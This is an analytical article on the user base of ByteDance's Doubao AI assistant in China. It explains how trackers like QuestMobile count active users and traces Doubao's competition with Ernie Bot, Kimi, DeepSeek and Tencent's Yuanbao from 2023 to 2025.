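# Doubao's user base and its lead among Chinese consumer AI apps in early 2026

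## What Doubao is and how its users are counted

Doubao, whose name means "bean bun", is an AI assistant from ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. ByteDance launched it in China in August 2023. Like ChatGPT, it takes typed or spoken requests and can answer questions, search the web, draft text and make pictures. ByteDance added live video calls with the assistant in May 2025. Doubao runs on phones, in web browsers and as a desktop program. The basic service is free, and ByteDance announced additional paid tiers in May 2026.

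When ByteDance released version 2.0 on 14 February 2026, Doubao was China's most used AI app by weekly users, according to the data firm QuestMobile. The size of its lead depends on what counts as an AI app and what counts as a user.

Doubao's main rivals in China are Qwen, from the e-commerce group Alibaba; Yuanbao, from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat; and DeepSeek, from the start-up of the same name. All three are Chinese because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and because Chinese rules require public generative AI services to pass a security review and register.

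### The app and the model

ByteDance also uses the name Doubao for a family of AI models, which it develops under the label Seed. The models produce the app's answers, and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells access to them to other companies. Tesla, for example, chose Doubao for the voice assistant in the cars it sells in China. A driver who talks to that assistant is using the Doubao model but is not a user of the Doubao app. A version of the app can also run on other companies' models. Dola, ByteDance's version for other countries, used models from OpenAI and Google until ByteDance began moving it to its own in February 2026.

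The distinction between the app and the models matters because both have very large usage figures. In April 2026 Volcano Engine said the Doubao models were processing 120 trillion tokens, or small units of text or other data, a day. This figure measures computing work and can't be converted into a number of app users, because one business customer with a busy automated service can use more tokens than a great many people chatting on their phones. Version 2.0 was also a release of the model, not the app.

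Doubao is also available inside Douyin. *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), an NPR story that Michigan Public republished, describes it as something like a person whom Douyin's users can message directly. People who use Doubao only there don't need to install the Doubao app.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

The usual measure of an app's size is its active users, the number of different people who open it at least once in a given period. *App Active Users*, a glossary entry from Unity, which makes software for game developers, lists the common periods as a day, a week and a month, giving daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU). Downloads are a looser measure because many people download an app and never open it again. Fortune (2024) used both measures to compare Doubao with Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company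 Baidu.

An invented example shows how far daily, weekly and monthly totals can differ. Suppose ten people use an app in February. Two open it every day, three open it only on Sundays, and five open it once, on the third Monday, when it is giving away milk tea. The app has two daily users on an ordinary Tuesday and seven on the day of the giveaway. It has five weekly users in the first full week and ten monthly users. All of these figures are correct, so the owner can choose which to advertise.

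Two ratios help distinguish regular users from people who only tried the app out of curiosity. Unity defines stickiness as the percentage of monthly users who are active on a given day, which is daily users divided by monthly users. The app in the example averages about 2.6 daily users, so its stickiness is 26 percent. Retention is the share of new users who are still active after a set period. One of the five tea drinkers came back the week after, so one-week retention is 20 percent.

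Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver whom NPR interviewed, ordered a free tea through Qwen over the Lunar New Year holiday and then went back to Doubao, his regular assistant. In a monthly count for February, he counts equally as one user of each app.

Daily user counts also depend on how a day is defined. Unity's day runs from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, so it starts at 8 a.m. in Beijing. A person there who opened a game at 7 a.m. and again at 9 a.m. would count as active on two days. This hardly affects comparisons within one system, but it is a reason for care when comparing daily figures from different systems.

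### How QuestMobile arrives at its figures

A company can count its own app's users from its server records. With the analytics tool that Alibaba Cloud sells to app developers, the app sends a record to the server when someone opens it, and the tool counts the different device IDs in those records. This count is nearly complete, but it covers only the company's own product, and a person with a phone and a tablet may appear twice because it counts devices. The company also decides what to include and whether to publish the numbers. Alibaba, for instance, had given no official user numbers for Qwen when NPR reported on the holiday campaigns.

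Outsiders therefore rely on trackers, firms that use a single method to estimate the use of different companies' apps. Journalists writing about Doubao cite QuestMobile most often. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* dates its main database of app use, TRUTH, to October 2014 and lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the users of its data, alongside investment firms. QuestMobile thus does business with companies it ranks, but this is normal in the trade and is not evidence of bias towards any of them, particularly as the three compete with one another.

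QuestMobile has made public only part of how it produces its estimates. Its website refers to ["massive proprietary data resources"]. A legal notice at the end of a report on smartphones from QuestMobile (2025) lists the firm's own databases, public information, data that companies have authorised it to use, and a survey platform called Echo. The methods it mentions include technical collection and sample surveys. QuestMobile adds that it strives for accuracy but does not guarantee it. The notice does not give a sample size, a margin of error, or an explanation of how the firm scales up from the phones it observes to the whole country.

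Other trackers disclose more than QuestMobile. WiseApp's *Data Collection Method* explains that this South Korean firm collects app use from a panel of more than 80,000 people who have agreed to it. WiseApp then scales the results to the population using the census, a national survey of internet use and the market shares of Android and iOS. If 30 percent of the weighted panel opened an app in a month, WiseApp estimates that 30 percent of the country's smartphone users did. An outsider can use the panel size to work out a rough margin of error, which isn't possible with QuestMobile. If the 80,000 people had been drawn purely at random, chance alone would move that 30 percent by about 0.3 percentage points either way. The true error is probably larger, because people who agree to join a panel are not a random sample.

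It is unclear what QuestMobile counts as a user. The smartphone report gives Huawei 288 million active phones in June 2025, a 22.7 percent share, which implies about 1.27 billion active smartphones in total. China Innovation Watch (2026) reported that QuestMobile put China's internet users at 1.28 billion in March 2026. These totals are so close that a QuestMobile "user" may in practice be nearly equivalent to one phone. *中国移动互联网流量季度报告* (2026), a quarterly mobile traffic report from the rival tracker iResearch, explicitly counts devices and gives a total of 1.462 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The two trackers' totals differ by about 180 million, so it is not surprising that trackers also disagreed about Doubao in February 2026.

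QuestMobile's app rankings and trends should be more reliable than any single total if the firm applies the same method to every app each month, because many of its errors will then push all the apps' figures in the same direction. Narrow gaps between two apps are less reliable than wide ones.

### What "most used AI app" means

QuestMobile sorts the use of AI into five categories and counts each separately. For May 2026 it gave these totals:

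| Category | What it covers | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-maker assistants | Assistants that a manufacturer builds into its phones, such as Huawei's Xiaoyi | 755 million |
| In-app AI | AI features inside apps with another main purpose, such as search; QuestMobile calls them plug-ins | 644 million |
| AI-native apps | Standalone apps whose main purpose is AI, such as Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek | 499 million |
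| Web | AI services that people open in a browser | 172 million |
| Desktop programs | AI programs for computers | 18 million |

Doubao ranks first among AI-native apps, which are only the third-largest category. *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*, by Vincent Chow, bases its ranking on QuestMobile's data for August 2025, when Doubao had 157 million monthly users. Headlines like this are common and easy to read as claims about all use of AI in China, which would have been wrong. In September 2025, according to QuestMobile figures reported by the news site Parameter, Doubao led the AI-native apps with 172 million monthly users, ahead of DeepSeek with 145 million and Yuanbao with around 33 million. But Baidu's AI search, a feature of its search app, had 347 million, about twice as many as Doubao. The AI features in Douyin had 215 million, and those in WeChat had 166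 million, slightly fewer than Doubao.

There is still a case for ranking the standalone apps separately. QuestMobile's smartphone report points out that people have to download, install and open a separate AI app, whereas AI built into a phone's own functions is available while they are doing something else. Search apps are similar. Some of Baidu's 347 million users may have wanted only a search result and come across an AI answer while looking for it. The AI-native count leaves out a lot of use, but it covers people who chose to get an AI app.

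Average use of AI-native apps is fairly modest. TechNode (2026), citing QuestMobile's study of the first half of 2026, reported that users across all such apps averaged 92.7 uses and 183 minutes a month, or about three uses a day of two minutes each.

The user counts for the five categories add up to almost 2.09 billion, far more than the 1.28 billion internet users QuestMobile counts, so many people must be counted more than once. In September 2025, QuestMobile counted 729 million monthly users of AI apps in total, with 287 million using AI-native apps and 706 million using in-app AI. If the total counts each person once, at least 264 million people used both, or more than nine in ten users of AI-native apps.

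Users overlap within the AI-native category too. TechNode reports 382 million monthly users for Doubao, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. These add up to 679 million, but the whole category has only 499 million users. People evidently use several assistants, as Li Hao briefly did, so one app can gain users without another losing them.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the AI-native total rose by 74 percent, from 287 million to 499 million, while the in-app AI total fell from 706 million to 644 million. The fall could mean that people left in-app AI features for standalone apps, but it could equally come from a change in which features QuestMobile includes. The two groups also overlap so much that a person can start using a standalone app without giving up in-app features.

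Doubao ranked 16th among all Chinese apps in the first half of 2026, with 382 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile figures reported in the news portal 凤凰网's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). WeChat was first with 1.154 billion, and Douyin had 1.029 billion. The list of AI-native apps excludes the assistants that phone makers supply with their phones, according to a note to the list. By mid-2026 this exclusion probably didn't affect which app came first. Those assistants are numerous as a group, but each is largely confined to its maker's own phones, and the biggest maker, Huawei, had 288 million phones in use a year earlier. In September 2025, when Doubao had 172 million users, Huawei's assistant could in principle have been ahead.

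Doubao is harder to compare with in-app AI. Its 382 million users exceed the 347 million that Baidu's AI search had in September 2025, but Baidu's figure may have grown since. ByteDance also reaches more people than the app's total includes, because QuestMobile classifies conversations with Doubao inside Douyin as in-app AI and those in a laptop's browser as web use. The number of additional people is unknown, since many of them presumably have the app as well.

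## August 2023 to December 2024: from late entrant to first place

ByteDance came late to chatbots. Baidu began an invitation-only test of Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba followed with its own chatbot in April. ByteDance had long used machine learning to recommend videos, but it was slow to adopt large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. Chief executive Liang Rubo told staff in January 2024 that the company had not started discussing GPT, OpenAI's family of models, until 2023.

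ByteDance set up its first large-model team in January 2023. The language group had about a dozen people and worked under the company's search department, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*, which drew on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Zhu Wenjia, who had run TikTok's technology in Singapore, returned to China to lead the work. ByteDance also ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia processors that year.

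By June, ByteDance employees were testing a chatbot code-named Grace. A company spokesperson confirmed the project to Bloomberg (*TikTok-Owner Tests ChatGPT-Style Bot After Joining China AI Race*, 2023), and one tester said it ran on several language models. ByteDance stepped up testing across the company in August, and some employees were unimpressed. A company representative called the chatbot "still immature" and behind the leading chatbots abroad (Jiang, *TikTok owner ByteDance ratchets up internal test of AI chatbot ‘Grace’*). ByteDance released it to the public that month as Doubao.

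### The rules of August 2023

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They applied to anyone offering AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, as TAG Alliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* explains. Companies needed clearance before opening such a service. If its content could influence public opinion, they also had to pass a security review and file their algorithms with the authorities, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023).

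Two days after the rules took effect, ByteDance announced an "external test" of Doubao. People could register without an invitation code, using a phone number, an Apple ID or their Douyin account. The authorities formally approved the first eight providers on the night of 30 August. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* lists ByteDance's Douyin Group among them, alongside Baidu, the AI company SenseTime and several start-ups.

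Baidu ended Ernie Bot's waiting list at about 11 o'clock that night. It had spent more than five months collecting feedback from invited testers and had received most of the publicity, but it could not offer Ernie Bot to the general public before ByteDance could offer Doubao. ByteDance's late start was therefore less of a disadvantage than the dates of the first tests suggest. Doubao also came out before two of its rivals. According to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*, the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi in October 2023 and Tencent released Yuanbao in May 2024.

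### The first app and the people behind it

Doubao began as an Android app and a website, with an iPhone version to follow. *TikTok Parent Company ByteDance Releases Generative AI Chatbot Dou Bao in China* describes an app with several ready-made characters: a general assistant also called Doubao, an English teacher named Elaine, a writing assistant and a chatty companion named Xiao Ning. The app could read its answers aloud, and users could rate an answer or ask for a different one.

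Users could also create their own characters. They opened a new conversation, named the character and shaped it by talking to it. Someone who wanted a music companion, for example, would keep bringing up songs and bands. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product “Dou Bao”* calls this training, but the app more likely drew on the earlier conversation than changed the underlying model. The article likens the feature to the AI companions that were becoming popular at the time. So ByteDance offered Doubao from the beginning as something to chat with as well as a tool for work.

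In November 2023 ByteDance gathered its AI products into a new division, Flow. *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023) reported that Flow took staff from Douyin and from Lark, ByteDance's workplace software. By early 2024 about 50 people were working on Doubao and its overseas counterpart, Cici, which ByteDance later renamed Dola. Insiders said the division was short of staff.

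Zhu Jun, also known as Alex Zhu, headed Flow's products. He had co-founded Musical.ly, the short-video app that merged with TikTok. Reports differ on when he took charge. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) dates his responsibility for Flow to March 2023, before the division was announced, while Liao and Zhu identified Zhu Wenjia as its head that November. Their roles later became clearer, with Zhu Jun running the products at Flow and Zhu Wenjia the models at Seed. Both units reported directly to ByteDance's founders and had their own rules for pay and evaluation, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*.

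Doubao was not an immediate success. It had about 2 million monthly users in December 2023, four months after its release, according to Tech Planet's sources. Promotion on Douyin and elsewhere helped double that number to 4 million in January 2024. ByteDance did not confirm either figure. According to Caixin's *Douyin CEO Steps Down as ByteDance Focuses on AI Race* (2024), Liang said around the end of January that the company needed to avoid complacency and make up lost ground in AI.

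### Overtaking Ernie Bot

By the spring of 2024, Doubao had passed Ernie Bot on iPhones. According to data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024), people in China downloaded Doubao almost 9 million times from Apple's app store in the year to April, and Ernie Bot 8 million times. Doubao also had the most monthly users on iOS, with more than 4 million.

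These figures leave out Android, so they cover only part of the Chinese market. In May 2024 ByteDance reported that Doubao had 26 million monthly users across phones and computers, more than six times Sensor Tower's iOS figure. Android phones and computers presumably account for much of the difference, though ByteDance did not publish a breakdown. QuestMobile's outside estimate of 27.5 million monthly users at the end of June makes ByteDance's total plausible.

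When Doubao overtook Ernie Bot depends on the measure. On iOS, Doubao passed Ernie Bot in downloads during 2023 and was ahead in monthly users by April 2024. iResearch (2024), which measured use on mobile devices more broadly, also found that Doubao overtook Ernie Bot in monthly users, but in June.

Ernie Bot's monthly downloads peaked at 1.5 million in September 2023, the first full month after it opened to everyone. By December 2024 they had fallen to 611,619, compared with 9.9 million for Doubao, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *ByteDance outpaces Alibaba, Baidu* (Li, 2025). Baidu reported 430 million registered users in November 2024, but QuestMobile counted only about 10 million people using the app that month.

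Ernie Bot's monthly total was also about 10 million in June. Doubao gained 28.5 million monthly users over the same five months, so most of the gain must have come from people who were new to these apps or already used one other than Ernie Bot. By the second half of 2024, Kimi was competing hardest with Doubao for those people.

### The advertising contest with Kimi

Moonshot AI was a start-up with no large app from which to draw users. Its chatbot, Kimi, became known for handling long documents. In early 2024 Moonshot announced that Kimi could handle 2 million Chinese characters at once, ten times its previous limit. According to Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty*, this advantage was short-lived, because within a month Alibaba had announced a limit of 10 million for its chatbot, and Baidu soon promised between 2 and 5 million.

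Moonshot also advertised heavily, especially on Bilibili, a video site popular with students and young professionals. According to media reports that Fu cites, it paid at least 30 yuan, or about $4, for each registered user it gained there. Investors had earlier put Kimi's average cost per user at 12 to 13 yuan. Fu dates the lower figure to the beginning of 2023, which must be a mistake because Kimi did not yet exist, but a rise in cost would fit a year in which many AI companies were bidding for the same audience.

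ByteDance had an advantage over Moonshot because it owned Douyin, one of the largest advertising spaces in China. Industry insiders told Fu's publication that for a time Douyin almost "banned" adverts for other companies' AI chatbots and gave its full support to Doubao. ByteDance then targeted Kimi's audience on Bilibili by buying the search keyword "Kimi", so that people looking for Kimi would see Doubao. Smaller competitors such as Zhipu moved their advertising to the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the social network Weibo.

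The claim about Douyin comes from unnamed people in a competing industry, and Fu gives neither dates nor a response from ByteDance. It is still plausible, because a company has an obvious reason to keep rivals' adverts away from its own users, and Pandaily had already reported that ByteDance was using Douyin to promote Doubao. Even without a ban, Moonshot was at a disadvantage because it needed ByteDance's consent to advertise on Douyin, while ByteDance could buy space on Bilibili as easily as Moonshot could.

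Neither company published what it spent. According to Jiang's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads*, the marketing analytics firm AppGrowing estimated that ByteDance spent 200 million yuan on advertising AI products in the third quarter of 2024 and Moonshot spent 150 million. These were the two largest amounts in an industry total of more than 500 million yuan. AppGrowing estimates an advertising platform's revenue from earnings reports, user numbers and advertising prices, then estimates how much came from each advertiser. It offers the results "for reference" only, and they may not include the space on Douyin that ByteDance gave Doubao for free.

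Kimi's spending then seems to have risen steeply. Zhang (2025), in *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze*, reports 199 million yuan for October 2024, more than AppGrowing's estimate for the previous three months combined, but does not name a source. The article also says this was about a tenth of what the shopping app Pinduoduo spent that month, though by its own figures it was about a sixth. Zhang puts spending on all AI apps at just over 300 million yuan, apparently for the same month, which would leave roughly 100 million for Doubao, Yuanbao and all other apps.

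If these estimates are roughly right, ByteDance spent about half as much as Moonshot for each monthly user gained. Moonshot spent about 350 million yuan from July to October, and Kimi gained about 17 million monthly users from June to November, or one for every 20 yuan. ByteDance spent at most about 300 million yuan, even if nearly all of the remaining October spending was its own, and Doubao gained 28.5 million users, or one for every 10 to 11 yuan. The comparison leaves out both companies' November spending, and ByteDance's total includes its other AI products. It's also unclear from these figures whether Doubao's lower cost per user came from people liking it better or from ByteDance owning Douyin.

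### How many users Doubao had at the end of 2024

Several trackers counted users of the three leading apps in late 2024. *China’s hottest AI bot?* (Jiang) uses figures from AICPB, a website that tracks AI products, and *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* (Peng) uses figures from QuestMobile. A third set comes from iDigital's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025), a study of how people use AI on mobile devices. Baidu had renamed its app Wenxiaoyan by then, but the table keeps the older name.

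| Tracker | Period | Doubao, monthly users | Kimi, monthly users | Ernie Bot, monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | Autumn 2024 | 51 million | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| QuestMobile | November 2024 | 56 million | about 22 million | about 10 million |
| iDigital | 2024 | 46.9 million | more than 10 million | more than 10 million |

Doubao is far ahead in all three, and its figures are within about 20 percent of one another. The trackers disagree much more about Kimi. AICPB ranked it third, while QuestMobile ranked it a clear second and counted more than twice as many users as AICPB did. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave an even higher figure of more than 36 million, which may include people who used Kimi in a browser. Doubao's lead at the end of 2024 was in apps. Kimi's website had led those of other Chinese chatbots for six months by December, although visits to Doubao's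 site rose 48 percent that month and narrowed the gap.

Later accounts often give Doubao about 60 million monthly users in November 2024, while QuestMobile counted 56 million. Press reports at the time gave nearly 60 million and ranked Doubao second in the world, behind ChatGPT. The higher figure most likely comes from AICPB, which ranks AI products worldwide and had already counted 51 million that autumn. The two figures differ by about 7 percent, which does not affect Doubao's rank.

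### Bought traffic or a better product?

Promotion probably did more than design to bring people to Doubao in this period. The app was free and open to everyone from August 2023, yet it had only 2 million monthly users by the end of that year. That number then doubled in a month while ByteDance was promoting the app on Douyin. Kimi's growth also suggests that promotion mattered, since its monthly users increased almost fivefold in five months of heavy advertising, even though the start-up behind it had no large app on which to promote it.

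Chen Yan, QuestMobile's research director, told Yicai that Douyin had more than 700 million monthly users and Baidu's search engine 600 million, and that these people were more likely to try Doubao and Ernie Bot than other AI apps. But Ernie Bot gained no users between June and November, so a parent company's large user base was evidently not enough to make an AI app grow.

Li attributes the difference to the products, saying that ByteDance often updated Doubao and added features while Ernie Bot seemed to change little. By the autumn of 2024, Doubao could produce images, audio and video, analyse data and search the web. A Beijing software salesman told Jiang that it was easy to use despite its many features. Price may also have mattered, since in May 2024 Ernie Bot was the only one of China's five leading chatbots with a paid tier.

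Baidu also advertised less than ByteDance, which weakens the comparison with Ernie Bot as evidence that Doubao grew because of its design. ByteDance and Moonshot, the two companies whose apps grew quickly, were the two biggest spenders in AppGrowing's third-quarter data, so Baidu must have spent less than Moonshot's 150 million yuan. A ByteDance insider claimed in December 2025, according to KrASIA, that Doubao had needed less marketing than any other ByteDance product of its size. That claim doesn't settle the question, because the other products were also heavily promoted.

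Retention should show the effect of Doubao's design more clearly. By the end of November 2024, Doubao had 160 million cumulative users and close to 9 million daily users, according to Jinshi Data's *160 million users lead the AI frenzy!* (2024). QuestMobile's figure of 56 million monthly users implies that only about a third of the people who had ever used the app opened it in November. About 16 percent of those monthly users opened it on an average day, which works out to roughly five days a month per user.

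Jinshi Data also put new downloads at 800,000 a day, or 24 million a month, while the number of monthly users was growing by an average of less than 6 million a month. Bloomberg Intelligence's download figures imply a much lower total for November, about 7.7 million, perhaps because they cover fewer app stores. By either estimate, some new users were only replacing people who had stopped using the app. Kimi also had trouble keeping users, and in November 2024 Yang named retention as its main objective, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*.

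## January to July 2025: DeepSeek takes first place and Tencent follows

Doubao ended 2024 with 75.23 million monthly users by QuestMobile's count, more than three and a half times as many as Kimi. QuestMobile warned at the time that the top AI apps were still far smaller than WeChat or Douyin and that their positions were not secure, according to 宋 (2025) in China Electronics News. A month later, DeepSeek's app, which had not existed in December, had more daily users than Doubao.

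DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its free app on 11 January 2025. QuestMobile counted only about 285,000 downloads from 13 to 19 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. DeepSeek released a new model, R1, on 20 January, and by 26 January it was receiving wide news coverage, according to TechNode's *The AI app wars* (2025). The app topped Apple's free download charts in China and the United States on 27 January. The next day it passed Doubao in daily users, with about 20.63 million to Doubao's 19.36 million, according to 宋. By 9 February, downloads had reached 110 million.

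The figure most often quoted for DeepSeek at the end of January is 22.15 million daily users. TrendForce's *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (2025) compares it with 17 million for Doubao and 53.23 million for ChatGPT. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* traces the number to AICPB but presents it as an average for January, when it must describe the last days of the month. The app had so few users before 20 January that it would have needed about 38 million a day for the rest of the month to reach that average, more than the 33.7 million people who used it in the whole month.

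宋 gives a much higher figure of 32.86 million for 31 January. DeepSeek was ahead of Doubao by either figure, but AICPB's may overstate its lead within China. DeepSeek was then first in Apple's app store in 157 countries and regions, so some of its users were abroad, while Doubao was an app for the Chinese market.

DeepSeek's lead is clearer in the monthly totals for February. In a report on competition between apps, QuestMobile (2025) put DeepSeek above 180 million monthly users in the month after its launch and Doubao above 100 million.

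### What drew people to DeepSeek

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek's app was free and showed users these steps. A product manager quoted in *The "Disappearance" of Web Search in Doubao* (2025), an article on an anonymous blog, says that seeing the model's reasoning made people curious enough to try the app. Fang Qi, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told 宋 that the combination of reasoning and web search was new to many users.

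OpenAI had released a reasoning model in September 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, but it did not offer its chatbot in mainland China. R1 was probably the first reasoning model that most people there could easily try. ByteDance had nothing comparable to offer in January 2025. It released Doubao 1.5 Pro within two days of R1, but the new model attracted little attention.

R1 was also a big story outside China, because it appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent on 27 January, reducing the company's value by some $589 billion. News coverage on this scale made advertising largely unnecessary. Sheng Xitai, a Chinese investor, remarked that DeepSeek had swept the world with "zero advertising" after Doubao had spent so much, though he offered no accounts to prove it. ByteDance seems to have paid about 10 yuan for each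 additional monthly user in late 2024. At that rate, 180 million users would have cost about 1.8 billion yuan.

DeepSeek struggled to serve all these people. On 27 January it had its longest outages in about 90 days and some users could not log in, according to SBS's *What is DeepSeek?*. Frequent delays continued into February. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), a study of AI apps for the tracker iResearch, still mentions the app stalling under heavy use and warns that this could make users harder to keep.

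### Tencent puts DeepSeek's model in Yuanbao

DeepSeek had released R1 openly, publishing the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer) so other companies could run copies on their own computers. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次* (2025), a Chinese policy paper from April, credits the open release with spreading DeepSeek's technology rapidly through the industry. The release also meant that a rival with more servers could offer DeepSeek's main attraction with less waiting.

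Tencent was an unlikely company to take the opportunity. It had been the last of China's big internet companies to launch its own large language model and chatbot app. Lu's *Riding the DeepSeek wave* cites an insider who said Tencent had long treated this business as defensive because it doubted the models would make money. It had advertised Yuanbao mostly within its own products. The marketing data firm DataEye put the app's iPhone downloads at just 1.18 million in the third quarter of 2024.

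By mid-February Tencent was offering DeepSeek's model in Yuanbao. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 February that selected users could choose between DeepSeek and Tencent's own reasoning model, Hunyuan Thinker. TMTPost's *Tencent's WeChat, Baidu Search and Ernie AI Agent Embrace DeepSeek* describes how Tencent was also testing R1 in WeChat's search function. That version did not allow follow-up questions or save earlier ones. Demand still exceeded Tencent's expectations, and from 18 February WeChat sent people who wanted DeepSeek to Yuanbao.

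Tencent increased its advertising at the same time. Until 15 February, Doubao and Kimi each had two to three times as many adverts as Yuanbao. From 18 to 23 February, Tencent ran 55,000 adverts, 345 percent more than in the previous six days, according to DataEye figures in Lv's *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*. It advertised in nearly all its own products and on Bilibili and Zhihu. It also bought the search keyword "deepseek" on Baidu, much as ByteDance had earlier bought "Kimi" on Bilibili. Tencent still ran fewer adverts than Doubao and Kimi had at their peaks.

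On 22 February Yuanbao rose to second place among free apps in Apple's Chinese app store, behind DeepSeek and ahead of Doubao for the first time. The chart ranks apps by downloads, so Yuanbao was gaining new iPhone users faster than Doubao. Yuanbao was still much smaller. QuestMobile found that it passed 5 million daily users 11 days after adding DeepSeek's model, while Doubao had 29.47 million on 4 March, according to QuestMobile data in *The "Disappearance" of Web Search in Doubao*.

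The new model and the advertising arrived within days of each other, so it is hard to say which did more for Yuanbao. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan also adopted DeepSeek, but by 李's figures it grew only from 8.4 million monthly devices in January to 9.0 million in March, while Yuanbao grew from 0.9 million to 42.9 million. Adding DeepSeek was evidently not enough for growth like Yuanbao's, and Tencent's advertising and the people arriving from WeChat must account for much of the difference. 李 also credits Tencent with providing enough computing power to run the model well.

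Some of this growth did not last. Yuanbao's average monthly downloads fell by 54 percent in the second quarter, and by September QuestMobile counted only about 33 million monthly users. In early 2026, Tencent tried again to buy growth for Yuanbao with a cash giveaway.

### ByteDance keeps its own model

Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, discussed DeepSeek's success at a company-wide meeting on 13 February. According to *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025), he pointed out that OpenAI had released a reasoning model months before R1. He said ByteDance had recognised that this was an important change but had acted too slowly, and that it could have achieved similar results earlier. Liang had made much the same complaint about the company's slowness on GPT a year before.

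He then told staff that ByteDance would pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" in 2025 instead of chasing daily users for any one product, such as Doubao. Although this suggested that the company would worry less about regaining first place, Liang also set a target of more than 50 million daily users for Doubao that year, according to the article on the anonymous blog, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost for part of its account of the meeting. Reaching that target would have required an increase of about 70 percent from early March.

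The evidence for the target is weak, though the two aims are compatible. Lv reports that Liang also spoke of increasing economies of scale, which for a consumer app would normally mean more users. After R1 attracted users with hardly any promotion, ByteDance may have concluded that it needed a better model to gain more of its own.

ByteDance also reorganised its model unit, Seed. It hired Wu Yonghui, a Google DeepMind vice president who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead fundamental research. Wu reported directly to Liang, and several technical leaders moved from Zhu Wenjia's team to Wu's, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Zhu turned to model applications. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* links these changes to DeepSeek. The timing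 fits, although ByteDance could well have begun recruiting someone so senior before R1 came out.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department "Seed", Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* describes Seed Edge, a new project for long-term research beyond the next version of a model. ByteDance also relaxed its performance targets for Seed's researchers and assessed them over longer periods, so that they could take on work with uncertain results.

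Unlike Tencent, ByteDance did not put DeepSeek's model in its main AI app. Doubao had not adopted R1 by late February, and in April the blog article said that ByteDance had refused to adopt it. Lu adds that ByteDance tested other companies' AI in some products while keeping its own models fairly independent.

Doubao instead got a reasoning mode based on ByteDance's own technology, which became available to all users on 18 March, eight weeks after R1. Ten days later ByteDance built web search into it. DeepSeek's app usually searched once and then reasoned about the results. Doubao reasoned first, searched for what it needed and reasoned again, often for two or three rounds. This could be a nuisance with simple questions. When a tester asked for the day's weather in Beijing, Doubao searched four times before answering.

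ByteDance kept to its own model, which put Doubao at a short-term disadvantage because it had no full reasoning mode during the weeks when public interest was greatest. But using its own model gave ByteDance more control over what Doubao could do and when it improved, while Tencent was advertising a model that people could also get from DeepSeek and Baidu.

### Doubao grew while it was second

DeepSeek's rise did not shrink Doubao. 李 gives monthly figures for the number of devices on which people used each app and for the total number of uses:

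| | DeepSeek | Doubao | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, January 2025 | 18.9 million | 48.2 million | 0.9 million |
| Devices, February | 88.3 million | 59.1 million | 14.1 million |
| Devices, March | 105.5 million | 74.1 million | 42.9 million |
| Uses, January | 0.30 billion | 1.84 billion | 0.02 billion |
| Uses, February | 1.98 billion | 2.21 billion | 0.12 billion |
| Uses, March | 2.28 billion | 3.29 billion | 0.73 billion |

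iResearch's totals are far below QuestMobile's. Its count of DeepSeek devices for the whole of January is even lower than the 20.63 million daily users that 宋 reports for 28 January alone. The two trackers nevertheless agree that DeepSeek was well ahead in February and that Doubao was growing. Between January and March, Doubao's devices increased by 54 percent.

Doubao never lost first place when measured by uses. People used it about 44 times per device in March, compared with 22 times for DeepSeek. In February, 44 percent of DeepSeek's users used it on no more than two days and hardly used any other AI app. Just over half of this group used DeepSeek again in March, about 6 percent used Doubao, and more than 40 percent used no AI app.

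Doubao had almost as large a share of such casual users in February, 43 percent, so it too was probably benefiting from the excitement about AI that DeepSeek had caused. The two apps differed more clearly among heavy users, whom 李 defines as people who used AI apps on at least ten days in the month. In February about 41 percent of each app's heavy users were fully loyal, meaning they opened that app every day they used AI. By March the share had risen to 53 percent for Doubao and fallen to 38 percent for DeepSeek.

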